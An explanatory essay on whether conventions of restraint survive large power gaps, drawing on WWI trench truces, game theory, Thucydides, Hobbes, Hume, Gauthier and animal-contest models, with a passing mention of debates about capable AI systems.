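# Do rules of restraint survive large differences in power?

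## Restraint, convention and power: the basic ideas

A rule of restraint is a practice in which parties that could attack or take from one another hold back. Neighbours leave each other's land alone, states keep treaties, and many animals give way to the holder of a territory without a fight. Such rules are common between parties of roughly equal strength. Moral philosophers have long asked whether they survive when one party becomes much stronger. The question has since come up in biology, bargaining theory, colonial history and debates about how very capable AI systems would treat people.

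### The trench truces

A well-documented case of restraint between equals comes from the First World War. From late 1914, the two sides on the Western Front faced each other from lines of trenches through France and Belgium, often 100 to 400 yards apart. In many sectors, the soldiers came to an understanding that each side would avoid doing the other serious harm as long as the other held back too. The British sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed this "live and let live" system from diaries, letters and memoirs covering almost all of the fifty-seven British divisions. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used Ashworth's material in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) to argue that cooperation can start without friendship.

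The truces arose without planning. Both sides brought up rations at about the same hour after dark, and the line was quiet for that hour. Heavy rain made attacks nearly impossible, and sometimes the shooting did not resume when the weather cleared. Some units arranged truces by shouting or signalling, but commanders court-martialled soldiers and punished whole battalions for it, so troops came to rely on tacit arrangements instead. One British soldier explained in 1915 that nobody shelled the road behind the German trenches, which was crowded with ration wagons, because an enemy who lost his rations would make sure that the British lost theirs.

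Retaliation kept the arrangement in place. A unit that went beyond the accepted level of violence could expect two or three shots back for each of its own. Both sides also showed what they could do. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and gunners placed a few very accurate shells where they hurt nobody. Yvonne Chiu, in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, stresses that the threat of damage always lay beneath the friendliness. Battalions rotated about every eight days, and the outgoing men explained the local terms to their replacements.

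Headquarters on both sides wanted to stop the truces, but between large battles senior officers could not tell who was shooting to kill. One unit kept a coil of enemy wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no-man's-land. Headquarters then ordered raids, in which parties of ten to two hundred men entered the opposing trenches to kill or capture whoever was there. Units could not fake these, because prisoners or casualties had to prove that the raid had happened. Headquarters also decided how heavily to retaliate, so retaliation no longer died down by itself. According to Axelrod, the British command took up raiding mainly to show the French that it was doing its share, and did not understand the system it was destroying. The truces failed because battalions lost the freedom to answer restraint with restraint, which did not require either army to become stronger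 than the other. The collapse of a rule is therefore not in itself evidence that unequal strength caused it.

Scholars dispute how much of this the theory of cooperation explains. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, point out that truces existed only about a quarter of the time by Ashworth's estimate, overwhelmingly between non-elite units, and that tunnelling and friction within each army also broke them. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, disputes Axelrod's assumption that shooting always brought a short-run advantage because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous in the next big battle. Gelman argues that holding fire was safer at the time, and that commanders had to manipulate the situation to make their men shoot. If so, the soldiers were less tempted to shoot than Axelrod supposed. The danger in shooting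 still presumably came from the enemy's ability to shoot back.

### What makes a restraint a convention

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), gave the analysis from which most later work starts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if five things are true:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
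2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would prefer general conformity to some alternative regularity, provided that at least all but one followed that one instead.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right is the standard example. Nobody wants to be the only driver on the left, but it would have worked just as well for everyone to drive on the left.

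The truces don't meet the fourth condition of this definition, because a soldier would rather face an enemy who never fires than one who follows the local custom and fires back when provoked. The economist Robert Sugden covered such cases with a wider notion of convention that in effect drops this condition. In this wider sense, which is more useful here, a convention of restraint is a shared pattern of not taking or not attacking, which each side follows because it expects the other to follow it.

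Lewis's example of property shows how differences in strength could matter. He imagines people dividing up grazing land, and supposes that none of them ever thinks taking another's portion would be worth the struggle, the bad example and the general loss of confidence. A much stronger neighbour might think it was. Lewis built his theory from the study of coordination games, and remarked that it resembled David Hume's account of justice and property. Hume held that it is in my interest to leave another person his goods "provided he will act in the same manner with regard to me". He also imagined creatures too weak to retaliate against anyone who broke that condition.

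Things other than a convention can produce the same restraint. A treaty is an explicit agreement, such as the 1899 Hague ban on hollow-point bullets or the Geneva Conventions on prisoners of war. A treaty's existence does not show why the parties keep it. They may expect the same in return, fear punishment, or think it right.

Fear of a stronger party is one-sided, as it was between the trench soldiers and their own headquarters. Headquarters could punish the men but they could not punish it, so they obeyed the orders it could check and evaded many of the others. Nothing in this arrangement required headquarters to show restraint in return.

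An internalised norm is a rule that an agent follows even when breaking it would go unpunished and would benefit the agent. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology in the evolution of human groups* describes such norms as goals in themselves, which move people to act regardless of other payoffs and sanctions. People who have internalised a norm may keep to it even when those around them do not, according to *How we learn social norms*. An internalised norm therefore differs from a convention, which no longer serves its purpose once the other side stops conforming.

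In the trenches, one may have turned into the other. After a German salvo landed during a quiet spell, a soldier from a Saxon regiment climbed onto his parapet and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Axelrod reads this as moral regret, and argues that long cooperation had made the two sides care about each other. But the apology was also a sensible way to avoid a reprisal, so it isn't clear evidence of regret. The unease of American drone operators, which Chiu describes in the essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, is a clearer case because they run no physical risk from the people they target. Many still feel that killing without sharing the danger is unfair. They went on killing, however, which suggests that a norm can trouble people without being strong enough to stop them.

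### Payoffs, equilibria and repeated games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes these distinctions more exact. A payoff is a number that represents how much a party wants an outcome. An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no party could do better by changing only its own action. An equilibrium need not be fair or good for anyone. For example, a peace in which the weak hand over most of what they have can be an equilibrium if resisting would leave them with less.

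Axelrod saw the fighting in the trenches as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the game, each side gets 2 if both hold back. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 0. In a single meeting, a side never does worse by attacking than by holding back, and it does better if the other side holds back.

In a repeated game the same parties meet again and again, and each can make its conduct depend on what the other did before. How much this helps depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values the next period compared with this one. Holding back forever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ... = 2/(1 − δ). Attacking brings 3 at once and then nothing, if the other side never forgives. Restraint is therefore at least as good as attacking when 2/(1 − δ) is at least 3, which means a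 δ of at least 1/3. If the victim instead retaliates for one round, which the offender accepts without hitting back, and then forgives, the attacker gets 3 and then 0 where restraint would have brought 2 and then 2. Restraint then requires a δ of at least 1/2, so the parties must be more patient when punishment is milder. A party that expects to leave soon acts as if its δ were low.

A side so strong that open hostilities barely hurt it might get 1.5 a round from them instead of 0. Even against an opponent who never forgives, it will then hold back only if its δ is at least 2/3. If it gets 2 a round or more from hostilities, no amount of patience will make it hold back, because the weaker side can't threaten it with anything worse than peace. Restraint can fail in this way even if the weaker side's own payoffs stay the same.

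Biologists need a notion of stability that does not depend on foresight. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a way of behaving that, once common in a population, no rare alternative can displace. One example is the rule "fight for what you hold, and give way over what another holds". Suppose the thing held is worth 2, two animals that share it get 1 each, and two that fight over it get −1 each. A newcomer that challenges a holder then gets −1 instead of the 0 it would get by retreating, and a holder that offers to share gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get by standing firm. Every departure from the rule leaves the animal that tries it worse off, so the rule is an ESS.

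The result holds only if fighting is worse than retreating. The encyclopedia's illustration of the rule does not meet this condition, because it gives each fighter 1/2 and the one who retreats 0, so the newcomer should always fight. Greater strength, or anything else that makes fighting less harmful to one side, likewise weakens that side's reason to follow the rule.

### The five parts of a power gap

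A power gap is a difference in what each side can take from, impose on or withhold from the other. It has five parts: the chance of winning an all-out fight, the harm the weaker side can still inflict, the ability to leave, the stronger side's need for the weaker, and what each side knows about their relative strength. There can be a gap in one part without a gap in the others, and the First World War has examples of each.

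Allied commanders expected to win a war of attrition because equal losses would exhaust Germany first. This advantage did not help an Allied soldier in a quiet sector, where killing five Germans meant losing five men on his own side.

The ability to inflict harm was also uneven because gunners sat well behind the front, where the enemy could hardly reach them. They therefore had less reason than the infantry to keep a truce. The infantry gave them delicacies to win their favor and asked new artillery observers not to start trouble. Northcott and Alexandrova, citing Ashworth, report that the enemy retaliated indirectly by shelling the infantry in front of the guns, and that the infantry then pressed their own gunners to stop.

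A private soldier could not defeat or do much damage to the army that commanded him, but he could sometimes leave it. Bargaining theorists call what a party can get by going elsewhere its outside option. For some British soldiers in the First World War, that option was imprisonment in a German camp. *Why Blackadder Goes Forth could have been a lot funnier (2013)*, an essay on how soldiers avoided combat, quotes the British Army Council's complaint that desertion to the enemy had become a serious and growing problem, particularly after the battle of Passchendaele in 1917.

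Being needed gives people some protection against removal, but much less against bad terms. The same army needed its men, but this did not improve their lot. When some of them committed offences for the safety of a military prison, the army responded with a law that let it suspend sentences and keep convicted men on active service.

One side can learn more about the other's strength without that strength changing. A German sniper who cut a hole in a cottage wall was no more dangerous than before, but the British now knew what he could do.

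A capability gap, meaning a difference in skill or intelligence, may create a large difference in some of these parts but not in others. The trench mortar officer had the training and the weapon to drop bombs straight into the German line, but one soldier called him the most unpopular man in the trenches because the answering fire fell on everyone around him. A party that is better at planning or invention may likewise still be open to retaliation, or dependent on the weaker side's work. Its abilities may in time remove both limits, by supplying better defences and substitutes for that work, but whether they do has to be established case by case.

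### Three meanings of breakdown

People who ask whether a rule of restraint "breaks down" may mean any of three outcomes. One is open fighting, as in the sectors with repeated raids.

Another possibility is one-sided yielding, in which the weaker party stops defending what it used to hold and the stronger party takes it, so nobody is hurt. Peace continues, but on worse terms for the weaker party. An observer who counted only battles would see no change, or even an improvement.

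The last is the removal of the weaker party by killing, expulsion or absorption, which leaves no one for the stronger party to share a rule with. The truces reveal little about this, because a battalion that suffered heavy losses usually received replacements and stayed in the line, so the units on both sides went on facing each other.

These outcomes have different causes. Two sides that misjudge each other may fight even though both would prefer a settlement. When the gap in power is obvious to everyone, the weaker side may yield without fighting. Whether the weaker side is removed depends more on whether the stronger side has any use for it and on how much effort and loss removing it would involve.

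The question of whether restraint survives large differences in power therefore has three parts. When does a convention of restraint stop being an equilibrium as one side pulls ahead in some or all of the five respects? Does fighting, yielding or removal follow? And can an internalised norm give the stronger party a reason to hold back when the convention no longer does?

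## Whether justice requires rough equality of power

Philosophers have long disputed whether justice applies between parties of very unequal power. Justice here means the part of morality that gives people claims on one another, such as property rights. If justice applies only between rough equals, a strong party that takes from a helpless one may be cruel, but does it no injustice. David Hume's version of this view is the best known, but the idea is much older.

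### The Athenians at Melos

In 416 BC, during a long war with Sparta, Athens sent an expedition to Melos, an island colony of Sparta that refused to join the Athenian empire. The force had 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers, according to Thucydides in *The Peloponnesian War*. Before attacking, the generals sent envoys to the island's leaders. Thucydides presents the talks as a dialogue, and nobody knows how much of it he invented.

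The envoys decline to argue whether Athens is in the right. In Richard Crawley's translation, they say that right is in question only "between equals in power", and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". In another translation of the *Melian Dialogue*, the standard of justice depends on "the equality of power to compel". This wording suggests why equality might matter. Two parties that can each compel the other have to find terms that both accept, and arguments about fairness help them do it, whereas a party that nobody can compel does not need the other side's agreement.

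The Melians reply by appealing to Athens's interests. They say that the custom of listening to appeals to fairness protects everyone in danger, and that Athens may need it when its empire falls. They add that attacking a neutral island will turn other neutrals into enemies. The envoys answer that they accept the first risk and that neutrals on the mainland hardly worry them. They worry about their own subjects, who would conclude that Athens had spared Melos out of fear. Athens therefore refuses to hold back more because of how its subjects would react than because of Melos itself.

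The envoys offered peace on worse terms, under which Melos would pay tribute and keep its land. The Melians refused, hoping for help from Sparta, and the Athenians besieged them. The Melians twice captured part of the siege lines, once killing some of the besiegers and carrying off grain. Athens sent reinforcements, and after treachery inside the city the Melians surrendered. The Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and settled five hundred colonists on the island. The envoys had said that Athens would gain by not destroying Melos. The Melians could resist, but not enough to make Athens give up or offer better terms.

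### Hobbes on natural equality

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes denies that individual people are ever as unequal as Athens and Melos. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, because prudence comes from experience, which everyone gains at the same rate.

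In Hobbes's account, equality does not by itself make people hold back. When two equals want the same thing, each has some hope of getting it, so they become enemies, and each has reason to strike first for safety. But nobody can win the resulting war for good, so each person has reason to give up the right to take whatever he likes, provided that others do the same. Hobbes says nothing is unjust until a common power exists to enforce this bargain.

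In a later chapter of *Leviathan*, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes also considers someone too strong to resist. He argues that people give up their natural right to rule everyone else only because they can't impose their rule by force. A man of "power irresistible" would have had no reason to give up that right, and could have ruled everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes uses this argument to explain why God has the right to make innocent people suffer.

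Hobbes's defence of keeping agreements also depends on equality. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, an imaginary opponent called the Fool asks why anyone should keep a covenant if breaking it would make him strong enough to ignore other people's power. Hobbes answers that nobody can survive without allies, and that allies will not knowingly accept a man who thinks it reasonable to cheat them. A cheat who prospers does so only through other people's mistakes, which he could not reasonably have counted on. This is a good answer to an ordinary human being, but a party that needed no allies could accept every step of it and still break the covenant.

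Hobbes adds that even if nature had made people unequal, they would have to treat one another as equals, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. This argument depends on what people are willing to fight for. The Melians were willing to fight, but Athens was strong enough to refuse them equal terms anyway.

### Hume's argument

Hume agreed with Hobbes that justice depends on people's circumstances, but he left room for duties of another kind. *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), begins by describing conditions in which justice would be useless. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need property. The same would be true if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves. In a famine or after a shipwreck, people may take what they need to survive, whoever owns it. A good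 man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with anyone's sword, and a nation at war with an enemy that observes no rules has to stop observing them too. Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce but not desperately so, and people favour themselves and their friends but can see the advantage of fair dealing. Philosophers now call such conditions the circumstances of justice, a term John Rawls popularised.

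Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among us that are far weaker than we are in both body and mind. They can't resist us, and however badly we provoke them, they can never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume concludes that we should treat them gently, but that we would not be under any restraint of justice toward them. They would hold their possessions only by our permission. His argument has six steps:

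1. The rules of justice owe their existence and their authority entirely to their usefulness to society.
2. Where circumstances make the rules useless, nobody has an obligation to follow them.
3. A rule that restrains one party in its dealings with another is useful only if breaking it would cause some inconvenience.
4. The creatures can't resist or retaliate, whatever we do to them.
5. Taking what they have would therefore cause no inconvenience.
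6. So the rules would be useless, and we would have no obligation of justice to the creatures.

Hume does not state the third step outright, and it is the weakest. The first step concerns usefulness to society as a whole, but by the fifth Hume counts only the inconvenience to the stronger party, even though losing everything would be a great inconvenience to the creatures. He justifies this by denying that people and the creatures would form a society, which he says "supposes a degree of equality". But whether such unequal parties can belong to one society with common rules is very close to the question he set out to answer. Anyone who counts the creatures as part of the public will think rules of property are very useful to it.

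Another difficulty, raised by the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, is that resentment is normally anger at an unjust injury, so it seems to presuppose justice. If so, Hume can't use it to explain how justice arises. He could avoid this by referring to plain retaliation instead, since an animal or a person can hit back without any idea of injustice.

The duty to be gentle comes from what Hume calls the laws of humanity, meaning roughly benevolence. Justice, as he describes it, resembles a convention of restraint, because its usefulness depends on others keeping to it too. Benevolence requires nothing in return and is like an internalised norm in that respect, although for Hume it starts as a natural feeling rather than a learned rule.

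Hume applies the argument to three real cases. He thinks animals are plainly in the position of the imaginary creatures. Europeans, he says, were "tempted" to imagine that American Indians were too, and threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity. In many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery, and were strong enough to keep them there as long as the men stayed united. But women had influence over men individually, so they could usually break up this alliance through charm and persuasion and come to share in the rights of society.

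### Equal strength or mutual dependence

Most commentators take Hume to mean that justice requires rough equality of physical power. Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, argues that he meant mutual dependence instead. Hume establishes his other conditions for justice by showing that it has no use at either of two extremes, such as abundance and desperate scarcity. Just after the passage on the weak creatures, he imagines people who are entirely self-sufficient and says they would have no use for justice either. Complete dependence is the opposite extreme, so Cruise infers that the creatures fall outside justice because they depend on us completely while we do not depend on them at all. Strength can't be the test, because many animals are stronger than people and Hume still excludes them from justice.

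According to Cruise, Hume's idea of society requires that the parties can communicate, coordinate, and hold each other to account. People with these abilities can solve shared problems by setting up conventions, and obligations of justice come from doing one's part in those conventions.

This interpretation makes Hume's view more attractive, but it does not fit everything he says. The creatures in his example obey orders and own things that we covet, so we could gain from them by giving orders and taking what they own. Slavery shows how the two interpretations differ. A master depends on the labour of the people he has enslaved, and they may depend on him for food. He owes them justice if the condition is mutual dependence, but not if the condition is an ability to make him suffer for mistreating them, and they lack it. His dependence gives them power over him only if they can withhold what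 he needs.

Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, takes the equality that Hume requires to be the ability to make others feel the effects of one's resentment. The weak creatures in Hume's example can obey, give up their possessions and resent their position, so they have something like social relations with their masters. But they have no part in making the conventions. Hume seems to assume that the conventions will therefore not cover them. Baier points out that this does not follow, since the law can give rights to children even though they don't make it. She suggests that the most charitable reading of Hume is that the weak can't depend on rules that serve the interests of the strong to protect them. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that the strong owe them no justice.

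Baier also thinks Hume added the condition because he was thinking about women. Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* did not mention equality of power, but it had a chapter on the special duties of chastity that society imposed on women. This raised the question of whether women had been parties to the conventions, or whether men had made them for their own benefit.

### Gauthier and mutual benefit

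The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier revived Hobbes's project using game theory. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tries to show that a rational person who cares only about his own interests would accept moral limits on how he pursues them. But economists usually define rationality as getting as much as possible of what one wants, which seems to leave no room for limits. Gauthier's answer starts from the fact that people who each pursue their own advantage directly often all end up worse off than they need to be, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

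Gauthier imagines a "constrained maximizer", who holds back whenever he expects the other side to do the same, even when he could gain by attacking. According to Wikipedia's article on *Morals by Agreement*, two such people who recognise each other will cooperate, and under plausible conditions they do better than people who look for chances to exploit others. Constrained maximizers have internalised their principles, so they would not cheat an equal even in a single meeting. But they adopted these principles because they benefit from having them, and they apply them only to others who can be expected to comply.

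On Gauthier's account, accepting a limit is rational only if it brings the agent benefits from cooperation that he would otherwise lose. A party with nothing to offer provides no such benefits, so the account leaves it out. Gauthier accordingly holds that beings can expect cooperation to benefit them all only if their abilities are roughly equal or complement each other. Horses have done a great deal of useful work for people, but on this account moral constraints still do not protect them, presumably because people could get that work without making any agreement. A weaker party with a rare skill would be in a better position, as long as the stronger party could not force it to use the skill.

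Gauthier accepted that people with severe congenital disabilities, like animals, fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Yet Lehning writes in *Right constraints?* that the essence of morality for Gauthier is "not taking advantage". Many critics would say that this idea matters most when dealing with people who can't defend themselves.

### Objections and replies

The political philosopher Brian Barry objected that human beings might one day be the weaker party. In his example, reported in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015), humans meet a species with far more advanced technology. By Hume's reasoning, this species would owe us no justice. Barry added that justice would lapse even among human beings, but this does not follow, because people could presumably still help and harm one another. The main point of the example is that people may accept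 the principle when it favours them but not when it doesn't.

A follower of Hume can reply that the newcomers would still have a duty to treat us gently. Zagorac argues that this duty would protect us poorly. People can feel for anyone, but they mostly act on behalf of those close to them, and not reliably even then. The duty also leaves the strong free to put their own interests first and to decide what is good for the weak. Zagorac takes up an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which space travellers find rational beings whose planet is heading for an ecological disaster. The beings understand the danger but refuse to leave, so the travellers move them by force, believing that this is for the beings' own good.

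Hume's earlier work makes the reply look even weaker. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he argues that kindness can't be the original motive for respecting property, because it would fail whenever the owner was an enemy, a miser or someone we have good reason to hate. He adds that most people feel no benevolence at all toward a great many others. The weak creatures of the *Enquiry* would have only kindness to rely on.

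Allen Buchanan's objection concerns people who can't contribute to cooperation. He calls theories like Gauthier's "justice as reciprocity", because they give rights only to those who can benefit or harm others. He contrasts them with subject-centred justice, in which a being's rights depend on its own features, such as its needs or its capacity to suffer. Buchanan warns that if only contributors had rights, others might use people who can't contribute in pain experiments or bullet tests, or even kill them for food.

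Cruise replies on Hume's behalf that this confuses justice with the whole of morality. For Hume, people have a moral obligation to do something if we would, considering the matter impartially, disapprove of their failing to do it. This test can produce strict duties to people with severe disabilities, to future generations and to animals, even if they are not duties of justice. The reply depends on this second source of obligation, which Gauthier lacks because he derives moral constraints from mutual benefit alone. On his theory, only affection or some other personal motive would protect people who have nothing to offer.

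Subject-centred justice avoids the problem raised by Buchanan's examples, but it has difficulty explaining people's motive to comply. Under reciprocity theories, everyone who is bound has a self-interested reason to comply. Defenders of a theory that grounds rights in the needs of the weak must either identify another motive or accept that some people may have duties they have no selfish reason to perform. Most people already accept this about parents and children.

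Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), objects that Hume's conditions exclude women, people with physical and mental disabilities, and animals. In a reply cited by Zagorac, Simon Hope argues that human beings depend on one another and that Hume, by writing of another "species", ruled out such extreme inequality between humans. This answers the objection for women and most disabled people, but not for those who can't take part in cooperation at all. Cruise accepts that they fall outside justice in Hume's sense, and argues only that we may still have strict duties to them.

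Contractarians, who base morality on an agreement, have a different reply. Critics often assume that such theories must exclude anyone who can't actually make an agreement, including small children. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, answers that modern contractarians mean only a hypothetical agreement. This helps people who can't speak or consent, but it doesn't in itself help those who would have nothing to offer even if they could speak, because the other parties would still gain nothing by including them.

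Other theorists change the terms of the agreement so that strength gives no advantage. Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing how strong or talented they were, and T. M. Scanlon asks which rules nobody could reasonably reject. Hume's creatures would have moral standing of their own under either theory, because they are rational. Animals would not, according to *Contractualism on animals*, lecture notes from the University of Maryland, because such an agreement gives that standing only to rational agents. Making animals stronger would therefore not give them standing.

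Nussbaum traces the problem to an assumption that the people who make the rules are the same people the rules are for. Baier's example of children shows that the two groups can differ. Adults make laws that give rights to infants, who have no say in those laws and can't retaliate if someone violates their rights. But infants have adults who will act for them. A group with no power and no powerful allies could not count on anyone to enforce its rights.

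### What the strong owe and what they do

The Athenian envoys conflated two claims that need separate arguments. One is that the strong have no duty of justice to people too weak to resist. The other is that the strong will not in fact hold back.

Even if the weak have no rights, the strong will not necessarily harm them. Hume thought that people have no duties of justice to animals, yet many people look after their pets with great care. A strong party might also hold back out of habit or affection, or because a third party is watching.

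The strong may also fail to hold back when they have a duty to, so proving that the weak have rights does not show that they are safe. If Buchanan and Nussbaum are right, the Melians had a right to be left alone, but that right did not stop the siege. Hume says that Europeans in America threw off even the restraints of humanity, which he thinks bind the strong however weak the other side is.

The claim that a very strong party has no duty of justice to hold back is different from the claim that it will not hold back. The two can seem to be one because both are easy to derive from assumptions about self-interest. Suppose the party gains nothing by holding back. If duties of justice exist only where keeping them serves one's interests, the party has no such duty. If parties only ever do what serves their interests, it will not hold back. A person can accept either assumption without the other.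 Hume came close to accepting the first, but he rejected the second because he believed that people also act from benevolence.

How far benevolence restrains the strong is a question of fact, and the evidence includes the history of colonial treaties and experiments on giving to powerless people. Hume himself wrote in *Of the Populousness of Ancient Nations* (1752), quoted at length in class notes from Pomona College, that people accustomed from infancy to so much authority over their fellow creatures usually show little humanity. He thought that owning slaves had helped to make the ancients barbarous. If he was right, great power over others can weaken the benevolence that was supposed to protect them.

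## How much inequality a rule of respect can bear: the theory of animal contests

In many species, an animal that finds a territory occupied leaves without a fight. Biologists explain this by asking which behavior produces the most offspring, given how the rest of the population behaves. They don't need to assume that the animal feels benevolence or duty toward the owner. Hume thought that justice required some degree of equality, but he never said how much. For the simplest kind of animal contest, biologists can calculate an exact figure.

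### The Hawk–Dove game

Suppose two animals want the same territory. Winning it is worth V, measured in expected offspring. Each animal can escalate, which means fighting until one side gets hurt or retreats, or it can display, which means threatening but retreating if the other escalates. The loser of a fight suffers an injury that costs it D. If two evenly matched animals both escalate, each has an equal chance of gaining V or losing D. An animal's average payoffs are then:

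| | Opponent escalates | Opponent displays |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | (V − D)/2 | V |
| Display | 0 | V/2 |

If V is greater than D, escalating is always better. If D is greater, the better choice between escalating and displaying is the one that most other animals don't make. The evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is then to escalate with probability V/D. With V = 2 and D = 4, for example, each animal escalates half the time, a quarter of contests turn into fights, and an animal gains 0.5 per contest on average.

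Animals can do better if they can tell who was there first. In *Asymmetric games*, the biologist John Maynard Smith (1982) called the rule "escalate if you are the owner, display if you are the intruder" "Bourgeois". If every animal follows this rule, there are no fights, and an animal that is the owner half the time gains 1 per contest on average. The rule is an ESS whenever D is greater than V, because an intruder that challenges an owner then does worse than one that leaves. It is also a convention of restraint, because intruders leave only where owners would fight, and owners can safely stand firm only if intruders leave.

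Owners in this model are no stronger than intruders and value the territory no more. Ownership only gives both animals the same way to decide who wins. Maynard Smith (1989) wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, "It is almost as if animals could toss a coin". The opposite rule, in which owners leave and intruders take over, is stable under the same condition. Biologists call it "paradoxical" and have put much effort into explaining why it is so rare.

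### When one animal is stronger

Geoff Parker, another British biologist, came to the subject after watching male dung flies fight over females. He recalls in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) that the opponents were plainly unequal, so models of equal contestants seemed wrong to him. He introduced the idea of resource-holding potential (RHP), an animal's ability to win an all-out fight. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), Maynard Smith and Parker then worked out what happens when two animals differ in RHP and both know it.

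Let x be the stronger animal's chance of winning a fight, so that x is more than 0.5. If it attacks an opponent that fights back, it gains V with probability x and loses D with probability 1 − x. On average, it gets xV − (1 − x)D. Leaving brings 0. The stronger animal therefore does better to leave only if (1 − x)D is greater than xV, which is the same as:

D/V > x/(1 − x)

The weaker animal wins with probability 1 − x. If it resists an attack, it gets (1 − x)V − xD on average, so it does better to give way if D/V > (1 − x)/x. This second condition is much easier to meet.

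Maynard Smith and Parker call their animals "large" and "small" and do not say which one owns the territory. The same calculation applies to a strong intruder facing a weak owner, because the intruder's payoff depends only on its odds of winning and on whether the owner will fight. When the owner is stronger, the condition for the intruder to respect ownership is easier to meet, so a rule that protects all owners depends on whether strong intruders respect weak owners.

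The expression x/(1 − x) gives the odds in the stronger animal's favour, so a rule of respect can hold up to odds of D/V to one. If the harm from an injury is four times the value of the territory, the rule holds up to odds of four to one, or an x of 0.8.

| Stronger animal's chance of winning (x) | D/V above which it respects a weaker owner that would fight | D/V above which the weaker animal gives way to an attack |
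|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

As the stronger animal's advantage grows, the harm an injury must do to keep it away rises slowly at first and then very steeply. If the advantage is moderate, the fight needs to be only somewhat more dangerous. If the stronger animal wins 99 times in 100, the harm from an injury has to be 99 times the value of the territory.

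Suppose x is 0.9, D/V is 4 and V is 1. A strong intruder that attacks a weak owner can expect 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 if the owner fights, which is better than leaving. The owner can expect 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5 from fighting, which is much worse than giving way. The only stable rule is that the stronger animal takes the territory. If the two animals were equally strong, a D/V of 4 would be more than enough for owners to keep their territory.

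No fighting occurs under either rule. The owner leaves as soon as it sees that the intruder is stronger, so the peace continues, but the weak are no longer protected. In the model, fights are less likely between animals that know they are unequal than between equals. Both animals fight only if D/V is below the figure in the last column of the table, and that figure falls as the gap in strength grows.

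Even above the threshold, a population could settle on either rule, depending on where it started, because "the stronger takes" is stable there too. Maynard Smith and Parker think it unlikely that animals in nature settle on a rule by which the weaker wins, because the opposite rule can evolve from a wider range of starting points. The threshold is therefore the greatest inequality that a rule of respect could survive, and in practice the rule may fail well before that. Eshel and Sansone (2001), in *Multiple asymmetry and concord resolutions of a conflict*, modelled animals that differ in both size and ownership, and also found that priority for owners can survive a difference in size only under certain conditions.

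Contests of endurance seem to leave even less room for a rule of respect. In a war of attrition, neither animal is injured, but both lose more the longer they continue, until one gives up. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein (1981) divide the value of the prize to each animal by the rate at which that animal loses by continuing. The animal with the higher ratio persists and the other retreats. A rule that owners win may replace this rule only if the two animals' positions are fairly similar and owners tend to have the higher ratio anyway.

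### Whether the weaker animal will fight

The Hawk–Dove game also simplifies the harm that a weak animal can do. Only the loser of a fight gets hurt, so an animal that is unlikely to win is also unlikely to injure its opponent. But the ability to win and the ability to injure are separate parts of a power gap. Suppose that the winner also suffers harm h. The stronger animal's average payoff from attacking is then x(V − h) − (1 − x)D. If h is greater than V, this is negative even when x is 1, so an owner that is certain to lose can still keep its territory if an attacker would always suffer more harm than the territory is worth. If the stronger animal suffers less from injury, its D is lower, and the rule of respect fails at lower odds of winning.

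All of this supposes that the weak owner would fight if attacked. If it would not, a strong intruder can take the territory at no risk, and the threshold is irrelevant. While everyone follows the rule, being willing to fight does the owner no harm, because nobody attacks. But some intruders may attack by mistake or to find out what happens. The weaker the owner, the rarer these attacks must be for fighting back to remain its better strategy. If x is 0.9 and D/V is 10, just above the threshold of 9, an owner that fights back does better than one that only displays as long as fewer than about 1 in 19 strong intruders attack. If x is 0.6 and D/V is 2, also just above the threshold for that x, fighting back is better even when as many as 38 per cent of them attack.

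An owner might do better still by threatening to fight and running away if the intruder attacked. The Hawk–Dove game does not allow for this, but an earlier model, published by Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973, included such "bullies". Maynard Smith and Parker report that other researchers later found a mixture of bullies and hawks to be one of that model's stable outcomes. If many weak owners were bullies, intruders would gain by attacking them, and owners that really would fight would lose the benefit of being feared.

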